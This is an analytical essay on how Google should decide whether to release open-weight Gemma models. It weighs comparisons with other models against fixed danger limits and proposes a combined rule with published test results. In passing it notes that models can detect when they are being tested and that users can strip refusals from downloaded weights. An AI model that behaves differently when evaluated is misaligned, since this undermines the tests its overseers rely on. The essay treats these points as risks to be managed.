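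The conditions work better within one Gemma generation. Gemma 4 12B scores no higher than the 31B on any test in the team's main comparison, and both have open weights. If Google had fully assessed the 31B, it could reasonably have tested the 12B less, as long as it checked whether the 12B's ability to process audio created new risks.

If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That would be too slow for open weights, because the company could restrict a hosted model during those months, but people would keep their copies of an open one.

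The code uses a purely relative rule for theft. A company need not protect a model's weights from thieves if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it doesn't mean that publishing the weights would be safe.

### The case against a fixed limit

Dangerous abilities are hard to measure. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 concludes that the model had not reached the critical level for weapons, but describes "accurate and detailed technical capabilities" that might lower barriers at several stages of an attack. Competent reviewers could disagree about which side of the limit such a model is on. Google acknowledges in its safety framework that its assessments are often partly subjective. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that standard tests show only the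 minimum capability an attacker could get from the weights.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring one against a fixed danger limit. If both models take the same flawed test, the flaw may affect both scores in the same way, so the weaker model still scores lower. But the ranking doesn't show whether either model is dangerous, so someone still has to measure that for at least one of them.

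Any exact limit is also somewhat arbitrary. If Google drew the line at 6 of its 12 hard hacking challenges, a model that solved seven would not be much more dangerous than one that solved six. The right limit may change as defences improve. Tse and colleagues argue that a model that is unacceptable in a poorly prepared society could be acceptable in one that is well prepared for an attack. A company that sets its own limits can also relax them when they become inconvenient.

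These are reasons to review a limit regularly and explain each change, but they don't favour the relative rule, which also requires arbitrary choices. Google would have to decide which models to compare Gemma with and how far behind them it must stay. A limit is "fixed" in the useful sense if it changes in response to evidence about danger and defences, not in response to competitors' releases.

A harder objection is that Google's restraint may achieve little by itself. If Google withheld a Gemma model, developers could turn to GLM or Kimi, and Chinese companies would gain users and influence. Google writes in the framework that its recommended security levels for protecting weights from theft would likewise be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopted them.

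The July letter that Google signed, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the American military. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology.

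The objection is strong when equally dangerous open models are already available, but weaker when Google would be the first to release one. A limit on a few dangerous abilities wouldn't force Google out of open models. Based on the published evidence, it probably wouldn't have stopped any Gemma release so far, unless Google had set it well below the critical levels.

A strict limit on everyone's open models could also help Google's business, because Google sells Gemini. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a limit if Google published it and the tests behind it.

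Finally, a fixed limit could stop Gemma from improving. If Gemini passes the limit, a Gemma model of similar ability may be only a year away. Google would then have to stop improving Gemma or find a way to build a strong model without the dangerous abilities. The most promising method is to remove hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added later, with no loss of unrelated skills. But a user can still give such a model the missing information in a document, and Thinking Machines warns that a capable model might also work it out by reasoning. Filtering will probably work better for biology, which depends on specialised facts, than for hacking, which depends largely on ordinary programming skill.

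### A combined rule

Google could compare a model with others to decide how much testing it needs, and use a fixed danger limit to decide whether to release it. Google would still save effort on weak models, which is the main advantage of comparison, but it could not use a competitor's release to justify releasing a dangerous model.

Tse and colleagues come close to this. They recommend the most intensive tests, with an outside audit, for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standardised tests for one level with them, and lighter checks for one well below. Under their proposal, the developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a "red line" in an area such as hacking or biological threats, however it compares with closed models. Models in an intermediate zone get a restricted or staged release.

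The weakness of using relative position is that a model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Suppose the frontier passed a danger limit two years ago. A model one year behind has probably passed the limit too, but because AI is improving so quickly, it would count as well below the frontier and get light checks.

The EU's conditions suggest a fix, which is to compare Gemma with a model already shown to be safe enough instead of with the frontier. The combined rule would then work like this:

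1. Google chooses a reference model that it has fully tested without safeguards and found to be below the limit for open weights.
2. If the new Gemma model scores no higher on general tests and on short tests of each dangerous skill, Google does only light further testing.
3. If Gemma scores higher on any relevant test, or no suitable reference exists, Google runs the full tests on Gemma itself. These include attempts to remove its refusals and improve its dangerous skills by fine-tuning.
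4. Google publishes the weights only if the model stays below the limit with room to spare, regardless of what other companies have released.

The room to spare can be written as:

measured ability + allowance for test error + allowance for later improvement < limit

In an invented example, the limit on a hacking test is 50 points. A model scores 35, the test could be wrong by 5, and new tools and fine-tuning might add 15 over the following years. The total of 55 is over the limit, so Google would not publish the weights. It might still host the model, because if it retested every few months and could withdraw the model, it might need to allow only 5 points for improvement, for a total of 45.

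Gemma 3 would have needed little extra work under this rule. Gemini 2.0 Pro would have been a suitable reference, so a short hacking test might have been enough to complete the comparison.

Gemma 4 would have needed the full hacking tests, which Google may have already run. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't work as a reference, for the same reason as under the EU code. Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded the alert threshold, which leaves little room for improvements that others could make to an open model.

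A future Gemma model as capable as Gemini 4 would need full tests in every area. If it failed, Google could not justify releasing it by citing the existence of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Google would therefore have to change its current framework, which lets it count other public models in favour of its own open releases.

The rule would deny honest users a good Gemma model even when criminals could already download an equally dangerous one. Google could recover part of the benefit by hosting the model and giving vetted defenders access, though this wouldn't help people who need to work offline. The loss seems worth accepting for abilities that could cause mass casualties. For lesser harms, Google should probably set the limit higher to avoid withholding useful models for little gain.

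### What Google would have to publish

Outsiders can't check a rule if they don't know the limit or the results. The table lists the minimum they would need.

| Information | What outsiders could check | What Google has published for Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A limit for each danger, expressed as test results and set before the release | Whether Google moved the limit to fit the model | General definitions of critical levels, without scores, in a framework that may not cover Gemma |
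| The reference model and the reasons for choosing it | Whether the comparison is valid | A statement that Gemma 4 had the same safety evaluations as Gemini |
| Both models' scores on general and danger-specific tests | Whether Gemma is weaker at every relevant skill | General scores, mainly compared with Gemma 3 |
| Results without refusals, with the number of attempts, the tools and the fine-tuning method | Whether the result applies to a modified copy | Apparently nothing for severe risks |
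| The safety margin and the reasons for the decision | Whether Google allowed for errors and later improvement | A general commitment to release only if benefits significantly outweigh risks |

Google would also have to publish this before or with the weights. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* came out after the models, when objections could no longer stop the release.

Google is not unusually secretive for an open-weight developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that few such developers describe their technical safeguards in any detail. None of the technical reports it surveyed mentioned staged deployment or methods for tracing modified copies.

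Some test details should stay private, because a full set of weapons questions could help an attacker and developers could train their models on published hacking challenges. Google could give this material to an outside body such as AISI and let that body publish its own verdict. Such a report could follow the EU code, which requires companies to explain how they ran and scored each relevant test and to give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test.

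Outsiders can already do part of the checking. Anyone with suitable equipment can download Gemma 4, remove its refusals and test how well it can hack. They can't do the same with Gemini, and they don't know what score Google would consider too high. That limit and Gemini's results without safeguards are therefore the most important things for Google to disclose.

Google should also say in advance what it would do if it later found that a released model was above the limit. It could warn the authorities, ask download sites to remove the files, help defenders prepare, and hold back any stronger Gemma until it knew why its tests had missed the danger.
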